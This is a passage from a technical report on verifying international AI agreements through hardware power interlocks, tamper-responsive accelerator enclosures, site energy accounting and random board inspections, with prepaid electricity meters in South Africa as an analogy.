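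A guarded room also has no effect on accelerators that the host has already moved out of it or never brought in. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that tamper-proof chips that refuse forbidden work would be useless for that work even in an undeclared cluster. A board enclosure with an interlock inside could provide a similar safeguard.

Developers might accept a fairly expensive enclosure. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that they would tolerate a cost increase of 1 to 2% in typical scenarios, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with high-level political support. On a $418,000 server with eight B200s, 5% is about $21,000 for an enclosure around the whole server, or about $2,600 per accelerator if each is enclosed separately.

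### Getting the heat out

A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and an enclosure has to let that heat escape without letting tools in. The area of the opening depends on the coolant:

A = P / (C × ΔT × v),

where P is the heat, C is the heat that a cubic metre of coolant absorbs per degree, ΔT is how much the coolant warms up, and v is its speed.

Air absorbs about 1,200 joules per cubic metre per degree. Cooling one B200 with air that warms by 20 degrees and moves at 5 metres per second takes an inlet of about 100 square centimetres, more than half the area of an OAM board, plus an outlet of similar size. Water absorbs about 4.2 million joules per cubic metre per degree, so even if it warms by only 10 degrees and moves at 1 metre per second, it needs an opening of 0.3 square centimetres, a pipe about 6 millimetres across. Liquid cooling therefore suits a secure enclosure much better, and the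 newest racks already use it.

For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the opening with metallised foam. The foam blocks any straight path into the enclosure, and a radio sensor could monitor its exact shape. For liquid cooling, they suggest either passing the pipes through a similar protective layer or keeping a closed loop of coolant inside the enclosure and transferring its heat through the wall to an outside loop.

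They also mention putting the security layer between the chip and its cooler, where it would have to be very thin and conduct heat very well. A published security mesh, described below, is 0.243 millimetres thick, of which 0.129 millimetres is plastic and adhesive. If those layers conduct heat like a typical plastic (0.2 watts per metre per degree), 1,200 watts of heat from a chip with a face of 16 square centimetres would produce a temperature difference of about 480 degrees across them. The chip would fail long before that, so a mesh of this kind has to go around the cooler as well as the chip.

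### Seals and cameras

The simplest enclosure is a metal box with seals on its joints. A seal breaks or deforms irreversibly when someone opens the joint, so an inspector who recorded its appearance can later look for damage or a substitute. Seals need no power, set off no alarms, and cost little enough to use on every server.

Petrie and Aarne think it would be fairly simple to adapt the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material, especially as data centres usually have cameras already. They acknowledge that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but doubt that a host could do this to a large share of a data centre's accelerators without someone noticing. A simple calculation supports this doubt up to a point. If opening each seal carried only a 1% chance of detection, a host that opened 1,000 of them would have a 0.004% chance of going undetected.

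But that figure assumes that each seal is an independent risk, and a state that had perfected a way to defeat one seal could repeat it on all the others. Petrie and Aarne recommend layering several kinds of protection, which makes this harder because the host then needs a separate method for each kind.

### Conductive meshes

Banks and certificate authorities use hardware security modules, tamper-protected computers that store cryptographic keys. The strongest are wrapped in a mesh of fine conductive tracks. A circuit inside measures the mesh continuously and erases the keys if drilling or cutting changes the reading.

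The most detailed public account is *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (2019), in which Immler, Obermaier and colleagues compared two commercial designs before building their own. The IBM 4765, a plug-in card, has a flexible wrapping with winding tracks on four layers, no more than 0.3 millimetres apart on the most sensitive layer. The track layout varies between cards, and opaque resin covers the whole wrapping. A module from HP Atalla has two rigid covers with a single loop of tracks 1 millimetre wide and 1 millimetre apart, and contacts that open if someone pries the covers apart.

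Both designs reached Level 4, the highest level of physical security under FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic hardware. Since the mesh in one is about three times coarser than in the other, a verifier can tell little from the certificate alone about how hard an enclosure is to enter. Immler and colleagues explain that evaluators under certification schemes assume some attack will always succeed, and score the effort it takes.

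The switch inside an interlock determines how fine a mesh the enclosure needs. Replacing a core regulator requires an opening several centimetres across, which a fairly coarse mesh would detect, but touching an exposed enable wire might require a hole hardly wider than a probe. A designer can avoid needing a finer mesh by burying that wire in the inner layers of the circuit board, or by using a regulator that authenticates its commands.

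### Enclosures that generate a key

The mesh can also produce the key itself if it serves as a physically unclonable function (PUF), a structure whose random manufacturing variations are measurable but too small for anyone to copy. A circuit converts the measurements into a cryptographic key each time the device starts, so the key doesn't exist while the device is off. Damage to the mesh changes the measurements and destroys the key.

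Immler and colleagues built a cover on this principle from ordinary flexible circuit board. It measures 140 by 140 millimetres, slightly more in area than an OAM board. Sixteen electrodes on one layer cross sixteen on another, giving 256 points where the circuit measures capacitance with a resolution of about 1 femtofarad (10⁻¹⁵ farad). With tracks and gaps 0.1 millimetres wide, the design should detect any hole of 0.3 millimetres or more. They made and measured 115 covers and subjected some to physical attacks and environmental tests. They aimed for security comparable to FIPS 140-2 level 3.

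Heat makes such a cover harder to design because temperature also changes the capacitances. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) explains that an error-correcting code has to compensate for ordinary environmental changes without also compensating for an attack. The cover for an accelerator that alternates between idle and 1,200 watts would have to tolerate large temperature changes, which would make an attack more likely to go undetected.

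For an interlock, the key has one clear use: signing the module's "all OK" reports, which would stop if someone opened the enclosure.

### Why erasing a key is not enough

Hardware security modules protect a secret, so erasing it leaves an intruder with nothing to steal. With a power interlock, the host wants the accelerator itself, which needs no key to compute. The host can therefore cut through the mesh, let the verification module erase its stored data, and move the accelerator to an ordinary baseboard.

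The manufacturer could make the accelerator depend on a key, for example by encrypting its firmware or the settings that tune each chip. Petrie and Aarne doubt that this would stop a sophisticated host, because obtaining working firmware once, perhaps from a single employee of the manufacturer, would let it unlock all its accelerators. They add that a host might use probes to read a PUF's key while the device is using it, unless reaching the circuits that carry the key would first destroy the PUF.

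The enclosure has to disable the accelerator to stop an overt host. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* treats disabling the chip as an optional addition to erasing secrets, but it is essential for a power interlock. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do it. Capacitors could discharge into the chip at a voltage high enough to destroy it, which needs no change to the chip and would suit a retrofit. The chipmaker could build in thousands or millions of antifuses, tiny elements that become permanently conductive under high voltage, and design the chip to fail when they change. Nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, could melt part of the chip's surface.

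A fourth possibility is a small industrial detonator. BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) summarises eight tests on the Nvidia P100, an older data-centre accelerator, supervised by licensed explosives staff. Four tests destroyed the chip and one knocked it off its board. In the other three, the chip survived or the result was unclear. The talk abstract describes the method as reliable when the charge is in the right position. The better results support this, but eight tests with different arrangements can't give a failure rate for any one design. Dislodging the chip might protect a secret for a while, but it isn't a safe outcome here because a repair workshop might be able to remount it.

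None of those eight tests included a tamper sensor, and the abstract doesn't describe any test on an accelerator at its working temperature. It leaves a certified container for shipping and handling to future work. The detonator costs about $9, so permits, safety and the sensor would make up nearly all of the cost.

Enclosures can be useful even if they don't disable every chip. If they destroyed half of a fleet of 10,000 accelerators as the host broke in, the host would lose about $260 million and have only 5,000 working accelerators left. No published test measures what share a practised state team would lose, but it would be much lower for a host that had spent a year rehearsing on spare units.

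Petrie and Aarne's distinction between covert and overt hosts gives roughly the following match. Where an entry goes beyond their argument, it is inference.

| Enclosure | Against a covert host | Against an overt host |
|---|---|---|
| Seals and cameras | Good, if inspectors can return and examine them | Adds minutes |
| Mesh that erases keys | Good, because the module can no longer sign reports | Adds work, but the accelerator still runs elsewhere |
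| Enclosure that generates a key | Good, and needs no battery while off | The same, unless the accelerator can't start without the key |
| Sensors that disable the accelerator | Good, but a false alarm is expensive | Can reduce the number of accelerators the host gets to use |

### Powering the sensors while the accelerator is off

A mesh or radio sensor needs electricity to respond to an intrusion. If it drew power from the accelerator's side of the switch, each refusal to power the chip would also turn off the sensor. Capacitors meant to destroy the chip would likewise lose their supply. Petrie and Aarne suggest charging them during normal operation, but capacitors slowly lose their charge, and a refusal can last for months.

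The sensors and capacitors should therefore connect to the supply before the switch, inside the enclosure. They would then still have power when the module refuses to power the chip, but not when the host cuts the supply, which it can do by pulling a plug. The battery that Petrie and Aarne propose would have to power them during a cut.

The size of the battery depends heavily on the sensor. For example, a simple mesh circuit that drew a tenth of a milliwatt would use about 0.9 watt-hours in a year, which a small lithium cell could supply. A radio sensor that drew half a watt would use 4.4 kilowatt-hours in a year, as much as dozens of laptop batteries hold. The radio sensor could save energy by measuring less often, but each pause would give the host time to tamper with the enclosure.

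Batteries cause problems even in ordinary security modules. According to Immler and colleagues, the maker has to arm the IBM card at the factory, and the battery has to last through shipping, when heat and vibration make false alarms more likely. Suppliers typically ship such devices by priority delivery in insulated boxes with gel packs. The IBM card's operating range is only 10 to 35 °C.

The designer must also decide what happens when the battery runs low. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, say that a system must treat any loss of power as a loss of integrity, because someone could have altered the monitoring equipment while the power was off. This rule is tolerable for a module that erases keys, but a module that destroys a $52,000 accelerator could do so after a long refusal and a dead battery, even if nobody had touched the hardware. If the enclosure did nothing,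 though, the host could unplug it and wait for the battery to run out before tampering with it.

One compromise would require the host to keep the supply on and the module to report a falling battery well in advance. The enclosure would use its last reserve of energy to disable the accelerator, but only after inspectors had had time to replace the battery. This would protect a cooperative host, but a host willing to cheat openly would know exactly how long it had to wait and that the enclosure would then disable the accelerator.

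A PUF enclosure needs no battery, but it can't detect damage until it is next powered on. A host that has removed the accelerator has no reason to power the enclosure on again. Even when running, the enclosure may take seconds to derive a key, whereas active sensors can respond in milliseconds.

A designer could also avoid the problem by making removal destructive without using electronics. Immler and colleagues' design relies partly on strong adhesives, resin and brittle connections that tear when someone pries the covers apart. The designer might similarly bond an accelerator to its enclosure so that pulling it free would break the package. This would need no battery and cause no false alarms, but it would rule out most repairs, and skilled technicians might find solvents or tools that release the bond.

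### Detecting intruders by radio

A server or rack is awkward to wrap in a fine mesh, so Staat and colleagues' test of radio sensing, which can monitor a larger space, is relevant here. One antenna inside a metal case transmits and another receives. The signal reflects off everything in the case, so a new object or a moved cable changes the received signal. The system compares each measurement with a reference taken when the case was known to be intact. Radio sensing is a good candidate for enclosures that technicians have to enter, because inspectors could take a new reference after a repair, whereas a mesh can't be opened and sealed again.

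The researchers tested the system on a working Dell server with two processors. A robot lowered a metal needle 1 millimetre thick through holes in the lid to a depth of 40 millimetres. Over ten days, the researchers varied the computing load so that the processors' temperature changed by more than 20 degrees. With a laboratory instrument, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions. With a pair of radio chips that cost less than $5 each, it detected the needle at 90 to 108 positions.

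These results are encouraging for a verifier, because a host replacing a regulator or removing an accelerator would disturb the signal far more than a needle would. But the 117 positions, out of 170 where the needle could enter, were all in the part of the server that the antennas covered well. The system was also weak within about a centimetre of the walls, and probably on the underside of the main circuit board. The designer of an interlock would have to keep the switch and its wiring out of those places or add more antennas.

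The test doesn't provide a false-alarm rate either, because Staat and colleagues set the threshold so that none of the ordinary measurements in their data counted as an intrusion. In a year, 1,250 servers would go through about 45,000 ten-day periods between them, while their hardware aged and their fans wore out.

*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) considers a better-informed attacker, who has a copy of the enclosure to study and can transmit false signals. A state with thousands of identical servers would fit that description. The proposed defense is a panel of 64 small reflectors inside the case. The system changes the reflectors' settings unpredictably, so the attacker doesn't know what signal to imitate.

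Using a 7-gigahertz range of frequencies, the radio sensor detected a needle 0.3 millimetres thick at all 250 positions tested in a desktop computer. Such a wide range may break radio regulations. With a range of only 20 megahertz and fixed reflectors, the sensor missed the needle at 77.2% of positions. Better reflector settings recovered part of the loss. These results suggest that a radio sensor's performance in one case, at one frequency, is a poor guide to its performance in another.

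### Has anyone enclosed an AI server?

None of the tests described so far put a tamper-responsive enclosure around an accelerator running at full power. Staat and colleagues came closest to a data-centre setting, but their two processors gave off far less heat than eight B200s, which together produce up to 9,600 watts. Immler and colleagues' cover leaves room for a heatsink inside, but the heat must still pass through the cover.

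Commercial products show that server-sized enclosures are possible. NIST's *Certificate #3932* covers the ENFORCER R1, a level 4 enclosure from the company Private Machines that immediately erases its keys when someone tampers with it. The certificate does not mention disabling the hardware. HashiCorp's partner page *Private Machines*, which presents the vendor's own claims, describes a related product, the SRX1, as the first level 4 "cloud-ready server". A successor, the ENFORCER R2, was awaiting review under the newer FIPS 140-3 standard in September 2025, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. Petrie and Aarne report that nobody has publicly broken the level 4 devices now on sale from IBM and Private Machines, though someone did break an older IBM model. They add that makers publish little about how these devices work.

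Researchers have begun to study enclosures for accelerators. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which proposes recording the data that enters and leaves an AI cluster, cites a 2026 work by Happel on tamper-proof enclosures for accelerators as one available approach. For a power interlock, the most useful experiment would be to run a liquid-cooled server at full load inside an enclosure with working sensors while a skilled team tried to open the enclosure over several months. This would measure false alarms and the share of accelerators lost, which are the two most important numbers and are still unknown.

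### Maintenance, false alarms and secrecy

In the forum post *Some hard problems with anti tampering and their relevance for GPU off-switches*, Yonatan Cale argues that destroying the chip is easy but knowing when to do it is hard. Maintenance is one of his main objections. If nobody can ever open the enclosure, a minor fault may mean throwing away an expensive accelerator. If a key can open it, the fault might be in the circuit that checks the key, or in that circuit's power supply. This is a problem for a power interlock, which puts extra power components inside the enclosure.

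False alarms are the next difficulty. Cale asks what happens when a data centre's air conditioning fails and the accelerators get hot. An enclosure that reacts to the heat would let an accident destroy the fleet, but one that tolerates more extreme conditions gives an attacker more room to try things. Someone could also sabotage the air conditioning to provoke false alarms, and Cale imagines an executive giving up on tamper protection after replacing the whole data centre five times. If ordinary false alarms disabled 1% of enclosures a year, a fleet of 10,000 accelerators would lose about 100, worth $5.2 million. Board enclosures would spread these losses out, while rack enclosures would lose 72 accelerators at a time.

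This is a good reason for the enclosure to respond differently to different signs of tampering. If it detected an unusual temperature, it could open the power switch and send a report, and the host would lose some work. It would disable the accelerator only if the mesh were cut or the case opened. But the host would learn which signs don't disable the accelerator, and would look for a way in that produced only those.

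Cale also asks whether an attacker who obtained the design could easily get around it. Makers of security hardware tend to keep their designs secret, but rivals who sign a treaty can't, because each has to check that the enclosure contains nothing hostile. The design would therefore have to withstand an attacker who knows all of it. The IBM wrapping's layout differs from card to card, each PUF is inherently different, and the radio reflectors change their settings, so even full knowledge of the design doesn't reveal the details of a particular unit. Design errors are harder to deal with. Cale wonders whether anyone would build 10,000 units knowing that their tests catch only 90% of the important bugs, and concludes that a state with easy access to the accelerators would probably get past the protection without much trouble.

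He is more optimistic about a guarded site. In a reply to his own post, *Anti Tempering in a data center you control provides very different tradeoffs*, he imagines the accelerators in something like a military base, or in a shared data centre that many parties monitor. The enclosure then only has to slow an intruder and make the breach noticeable. Technicians can open it for repairs, designers don't have to find every bug in advance, and spot inspections can supplement the cameras. He is unsure whether a state that knew the design could open and close a box without leaving visible traces. He suggests preventing this might be very hard or might already be a solved problem.

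For accelerators already in service, this is the more practical plan. Sealed servers in a room that both sides watch would need no explosives, no new chips and perhaps no batteries. The plan depends on Cale's stated assumptions that someone would notice a breach and that serious consequences would follow. He also assumes that a thief would need months to put stolen accelerators to use. But a host that takes over its own data centre already has the building, power and cooling, and might need only weeks to bypass the interlocks. Guards could delay the host only while they held the doors, which may not be long in its own country.

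## Would inspectors notice that accelerators were running without consent?

A guarded data centre deters a covert host only if somebody notices a bypass. A bypassed accelerator uses electricity that the verifier hasn't authorised, and its board differs from an unaltered one, so inspectors can look for either sign. Meters can track the electricity continuously, but someone has to visit the site to examine the boards.

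### Balancing the site's electricity

Energy accounting compares the electricity entering a site with the uses that the verifier can explain. The unexplained power is

P_unexplained = P_site − P_interlocks − P_other,

where P_site is the reading on the site's supply, P_interlocks is the total passing through the interlocks, and P_other covers cooling, networking, ordinary processors and everything else. If the result is clearly above zero, something is running that the verifier doesn't know about.

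This requires a current sensor at every interlock. A switch in the main supply could include one. An interlock that acts on an enable signal doesn't carry the accelerator's power, so the designer would have to add a sensor to the accelerator's supply. That sensor would also make the cheapest bypass, imitating the enable signal, easier to notice, because the accelerator would still draw current through its normal supply after the lease had expired. To evade the sensor, the host would also have to run a cable around it, and the electricity would then show up only in the site's total.

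Suppose a 12-megawatt site has 10,000 accelerators that draw 1 kilowatt each and other equipment that draws 2 megawatts. The host reports 1% of the accelerators as broken and secretly runs them on power that bypasses the interlocks. The table assumes the site meter is accurate to 1% of its reading and the other equipment needs only 0.5 megawatts when the accelerators are off, mostly because there is less heat to remove.

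| | Consent in force for the other 9,900 | Consent withheld from all |
|---|---|---|
| Power the verifier can explain | 11.9 megawatts | 0.5 megawatts |
| Power of the 100 bypassed accelerators | 100 kilowatts | 100 kilowatts |
| Site total | 12 megawatts | 0.6 megawatts |
| Metering error of 1% | 120 kilowatts | 6 kilowatts |
| Bypass compared with the error | 0.8 times | 17 times |

The bypassed accelerators draw 100 kilowatts, which is less than the metering error, so the verifier can't detect them while the other accelerators have consent. When the verifier withholds consent from all the others, the same 100 kilowatts raises the site's consumption by a fifth. Energy accounting therefore works much better for an agreement that requires whole sites to be idle than for one that permits some of the work. The host could still avoid detection by turning off the bypassed accelerators whenever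 the site was supposed to be idle, but then it couldn't use them while the agreement forbade computing.

Better meters would help while consent is in force, but only if their errors are independent. If each of 9,900 sensors were off by a random 1%, the errors would largely cancel, and the total would typically be off by about 1 kilowatt. But if a shared calibration fault made every sensor read 1% high, the total would be 99 kilowatts too high, almost exactly enough to hide the bypass.

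A hundred accelerators on their own would need more than three years to repeat DeepSeek's V3 training run, assuming they were as fast as the H800s that DeepSeek used. Matching DeepSeek's 56 days would take 2,048 accelerators and about 2 megawatts, which is 17 times the metering error. However, a state with 20 such sites could hide 100 accelerators at each. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to train large models across several sites with little loss of efficiency, in which case small bypasses would add up.

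To detect the bypass at an idle site, the verifier needs to know the site's base load accurately. If its estimate of 0.5 megawatts could be wrong by 20%, the bypass would again be undetectable. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, warn against treating this overhead as a known constant, because the operator controls the fans, clock speeds and idle states and could use them to hide work. Standby power particularly matters for interlocks that act on an enable signal, because the small supplies that stay on could provide up to 600 kilowatts across 10,000 OAM accelerators. Actual standby use should be far lower, but the verifier would need to measure it. The site meter may also be less accurate at low loads. If its error were 1% of its full 12-megawatt range, it could miss 120 kilowatts at an idle site, so the verifier might want a second meter with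 a smaller range.

### Ways around the balance

The balance includes only electricity that passes through the site meter. A host could bring in an undeclared feed or run the bypassed accelerators from backup generators, which many data centres already have. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests inspecting for hidden power cables and unmetered generators, and comparing the metered power with the site's cooling, electrical equipment and heat. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, so accelerators running on unmetered power still add to the site's heat. But at a busy 12-megawatt site, an extra 100 kilowatts of heat is about as hard to detect as an extra 100 kilowatts of electricity.

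Fuel may be easier to notice. Running 100 accelerators for a year takes 876 megawatt-hours. A diesel generator that gets 4 kilowatt-hours from a litre would burn about 220,000 litres, which trucks would have to deliver. A generator on a gas pipeline would need no deliveries.

The host could also pass the accelerators off as something else, such as a new hall of ordinary processors. This is easier when many kinds of equipment share a meter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that each extra type of equipment included in a measurement adds error. A few standard meters can cover a whole data centre, but precise readings for single chips may require a new component between each chip and its power supply.

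The balance cannot detect accelerators that have been moved to an undeclared site, because their consumption moves with them and the declared site's figures still add up. Inspectors then have to count accelerators. The host could blame missing ones on ordinary failures. At the 5% annual failure rate used as an example earlier, a fleet of 10,000 would lose 500 a year, so 100 missing boards might not look odd. The verifier could insist on seeing every failed board before the host scraps it. It would also need to tell boards apart. Harack and colleagues suggest that a registry of chips could use something as simple as adhesive glitter and photographs.

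Finding the undeclared site from its electricity use would be difficult. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s need. It also cites an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, enough for the 100 accelerators in the example. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses have similar continuous loads at that size, so an outside observer could not identify a small AI site by its power use.

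Harack and colleagues think information about the electricity grid could still expose larger undeclared sites, although states may not want to share it because the grid is strategically valuable. A state could also generate the power covertly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers could supply. It also reports that chips' performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. After three years at that rate, the same computing would need about a quarter of the electricity.

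### What power sensors have detected in tests

Sensors can also record how power varies from moment to moment, which may reveal what kind of work an accelerator is doing. During training, accelerators typically alternate about once a second between heavy computing and exchanging results, so a large run makes the site's power rise and fall in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this rhythm as it drifts and needs only two meter readings a second. It found at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

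The most effective disguise varied the amount of work in each cycle. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but over a whole day the detector caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93 to 267% more computation to reach the same result.

All the power data in this test was simulated, so the test only begins to fill the gap in published false-alarm rates that Ansari identified. The simulation also left out batteries large enough to erase the rhythm by smoothing the load completely. Kimpson and colleagues mixed training with other work but never reduced training's share of the load below 20%, so the test provides little evidence about a bypass of 1%.

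Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the supply of a single Nvidia H200. Kimpson fitted a model to recordings of permitted work (inference and idling) and used it to flag anything that looked different. On the test day, the model caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if the same rate held across 10,000 accelerators, the verifier would get about 1,100 false alarms an hour.

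The operator can also attack this method by running training while the verifier records the permitted work. Adding 18 training samples to 340 calibration samples made the detector miss one disguised run entirely. The contamination also caused no false alarms that might have warned the verifier. Kimpson recommends periodically checking that the detector still reacts to known training, but this contamination was too slight for that check to catch.

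A verifier that has withheld consent has an easier task, because any substantial current is suspicious, whatever the accelerator is computing. But Kimpson assumes that the operator can't physically interfere with the probe. A host that powered the accelerator through another cable would bypass the probe. The probe also detects only changes in current, so an energy balance would need a different kind of sensor.

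Even a perfect meter puts only a loose limit on how much computing has taken place. In their study of covert compute, Kimpson and colleagues derive a limit from the energy budget:

hidden operations ≤ [(e_high − e_low) × N + ΔE] / e_hidden.

Here N is the number of declared operations, and e_high and e_low are the most and least energy that each one could plausibly use. ΔE is the uncertainty in the overhead, and e_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could use. An operator can do its declared work more efficiently than the verifier assumes, then use the energy it saves for hidden work.

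The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. With both limits applied, measurements on Nvidia A100s put the worst case for hidden work at 1.16 times the machine's capacity for declared work, which can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format. A schedule designed to match the expected energy hid at least 0.41 times that capacity. The worst case fell to 0.059 times capacity when the verifier could re-run the declared work under known conditions and other restrictions were added.

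A power interlock can't prevent this kind of cheating, because the hidden work runs on accelerators that have consent. But if the verifier withholds consent from the whole site, N is zero and the overhead is the only uncertainty left in the energy budget.

Much of the equipment for treaty use still has to be developed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists suitable analogue sensors and tamper-proof server enclosures among the open engineering problems. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes retrofitted power meters that could report chip-level energy use and confirm remotely that nobody had tampered with them, but could not report what the chip was computing. Expert views in the brief on hardware verification between states in general range from an estimate that it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to the view that it's impossible.

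### Checking boards at random

Inspectors may find altered boards even when a bypass is too small for the meters. The earlier formula for sampling finished chips also applies to boards, but it has to allow for checks that miss an alteration. The chance of finding at least one altered board becomes

1 − (1 − f × d)ⁿ,

where f is again the altered fraction, n is the number of boards checked and d is the chance that a check recognises an altered board. The table gives the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of success in a fleet of 10,000. It somewhat overstates the largest numbers, because inspectors wouldn't examine the same board twice.

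| Altered boards | Checks needed if every check works | Checks needed if half of them work |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 29 | 59 |
| 100 (1%) | 299 | 598 |
| 10 (0.1%) | 2,995 | 5,990 |

Inspectors have to select individual boards at random rather than whole servers, because the host could group its altered boards together. If servers held eight boards each and the host had put 100 altered boards in 13 of them, opening 38 random servers and checking all 304 boards inside would have only a 33% chance of finding an altered one. The host would have a good reason to group them, because accelerators in the same server can exchange data fastest. Checking 300 boards selected individually would take longer, since they would be spread over about 270 servers.

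More checks don't help if inspectors can't recognise the alteration. An added cable might be obvious, but a replacement controller could look just like the original, and a changed regulator setting leaves no visible trace. Inspectors could instead withhold consent and measure whether the core rail stays at zero volts. A host with a bypass it could switch off could pass that test, so inspectors would also need to examine the board, and to choose which board to check only after they arrived.

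Harack and colleagues think it is infeasible to inspect every chip frequently, since there are already millions. They suggest that inspectors could check all the hardware in a data centre at the start, recheck small parts of it after maintenance or at the verifier's request, and make random visits. They expect hosts to tolerate this, because someone walking through a data centre would see little beyond the layout, the equipment and its connections. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspectors at far more sensitive sites under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

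In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya argues that random sampling works well against a covert host because catching it once is enough. The proposal combines occasional inspections with continuous monitoring of who enters a data centre and which devices they touch. Cameras could help, since altering 100 boards would take technicians many hours. But Cankaya points out that an attacker can practise on replicas and use only methods that have proved reliable.

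An anomaly doesn't prove cheating, since a strange solder joint could be a bypass or a clumsy repair. Cankaya warns that a host that can plausibly blame malfunctions has less to fear from inspections, while a verifier that treats every malfunction as a violation will soon destroy the agreement. The parties would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate an anomaly and decide whether it is a violation.

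### Evidence from prepaid electricity meters

Prepaid electricity meters do a similar job to power interlocks, and utilities have installed millions of them. A household buys a code and enters it into the meter, which cuts off the supply when the credit runs out. The household can usually reach the wiring easily and can save money by bypassing the meter.

In 2024, the South African utility Eskom had to recode its prepaid meters so they would keep accepting new codes. Daily Maverick's *Eskom to get tough on illegal connections with fines and prosecution* (2025) reports that Eskom had recoded the meters of 5.64 million of 7.25 million customers and had fined about 100,000. The fine was 6,052 rand for a first offence and up to 12,000 rand for a second, with prosecution for a third. Only 15,000 of those fined had paid anything.

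The fines reached only the customers Eskom caught, 1.4% of the total, so the share who bypassed their meters may be much higher. Eskom lost 13,824 gigawatt-hours to theft in 2024, an average of almost 1,600 megawatts, enough to power 130 of the 12-megawatt sites in the example above. A utility can estimate such a loss by comparing the electricity it supplies with the electricity it sells, but this doesn't identify the households responsible.

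Eskom responded by auditing every household that recorded no purchases. A verifier could likewise investigate every module that stopped requesting leases. This kind of audit would miss a household that buys a little electricity and steals the rest, or, equivalently, a host that keeps renewing leases for a module whose accelerator is running elsewhere.

The authorisation system can fail as well. Daily Maverick reports that some Eskom employees had colluded to generate large numbers of illegal codes through weaknesses in the online sales system. A customer whose meter accepts an illegal code doesn't need to bypass the meter. An insider could similarly issue genuine leases for an interlock without permission, and neither the module nor an inspection of the board would reveal anything wrong.

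The problem has continued since the recoding. Theft, tampering and a hacked sales system cost Eskom 6.6 billion rand in its 2026 financial year, according to *Eskom’s R30bn profit can’t outrun R6bn electricity theft* (Mawson, 2026). Daily Maverick gives a figure of 6.4 billion for 2024. Electricity prices have changed, so it is hard to tell from these sums whether theft has grown.

New meters don't prevent bypasses by themselves. *Almost 400 new electricity metres in Alex tampered within six months* (Sowetan, 2026) reports tampering in Alexandra, a township in Johannesburg. *City Power halts meter rollout over free electricity loophole* (Mawson, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the city's utility extended a pause in converting customers to prepaid meters. The utility had found customers bypassing their meters and wanted to audit its records before resuming.

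Inspections of prepaid meters have caused problems in Tshwane, the municipality that includes Pretoria. *Prepaid meter tampering fines and scams leave residents on edge* (The Citizen, 2026) describes a family that had to pay 43,000 rand to restore its supply and says officials showed no proof of tampering. The municipality confirmed that scammers, apparently with access to its data, were offering to fix tampering records for 7,000 to 12,000 rand. *Tshwane residents left in dark over R25 000 tamper claims* (Coetzer, 2026) reports an allegation that a man was threatened after refusing to pay a bribe. Treaty inspectors would also need evidence that the accused party could examine, and safeguards against bribery and threats.

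The comparison is weakest in the kind of opponent each side faces. Eskom deals with millions of households that have little money or expertise, and it can disconnect them, fine them or take them to court. A verifier would face one state with a limited number of sites, which makes close monitoring more practical. But that state could employ specialists, rehearse its methods and deny inspectors entry, and no local court could make it pay a fine. A verifier could also tolerate less cheating than Eskom can. Eskom made a profit of 30.3 billion rand in the same year that it lost 6.6 billion, but a few thousand hidden accelerators might defeat the purpose of an AI agreement.

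## What could the interlock do to the accelerators' owner?

An honest host also takes risks when it accepts an interlock. A rival with the power to refuse consent could misuse it, but the most ordinary risk is that a module breaks and stops legitimate work.

### False shutdowns

A normally-off switch opens when its module dies, which protects the verifier at the host's expense. Suppose each module fails once per million hours on average, or about once in 114 years. If N accelerators each depend on one module, and M is a module's average time to failure, the fleet has a false shutdown every

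M / N

hours. For 10,000 accelerators, that is every 100 hours. A job as long as DeepSeek's 56-day training run would meet about 13 of them. Losing one accelerator usually stops the whole training job, and the host then has to restart from its last saved copy.

If each stop loses an hour to repeated work and restarting, these modules waste about 1% of the host's computing. The accelerators' own breakdowns would be more frequent, since 10,000 accelerators would have one every 17.5 hours at the 5% annual failure rate used as an example earlier. But if the modules failed ten times as often, they would stop the job every 10 hours and waste about a tenth of the computing. The modules' failure rate is an assumption, because no module of this kind has a public service record.

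Majority voting is the usual engineering remedy. Each accelerator gets three modules, and its switch stays closed while at least two of them consent. When one module fails, the other two keep the accelerator running until someone replaces it. A false shutdown then requires a second failure before the replacement arrives. Any of the three modules can fail first, and either of the other two can fail next, so if a replacement takes r hours, each accelerator's rate of false shutdowns is roughly

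(3 / M) × (2r / M) = 6r / M².

The table compares four arrangements for a fleet of 10,000, assuming that the host replaces a failed module within 24 hours.

| Modules per accelerator | False shutdowns in the fleet | Modules the host must subvert |
|---|---|---|
| One | Every 100 hours | One |
| Two, and either can consent | Every 240 years | One |
| Two, and both must consent | Every 50 hours | Two |
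| Three, and two must consent | Every 79 years | Two |

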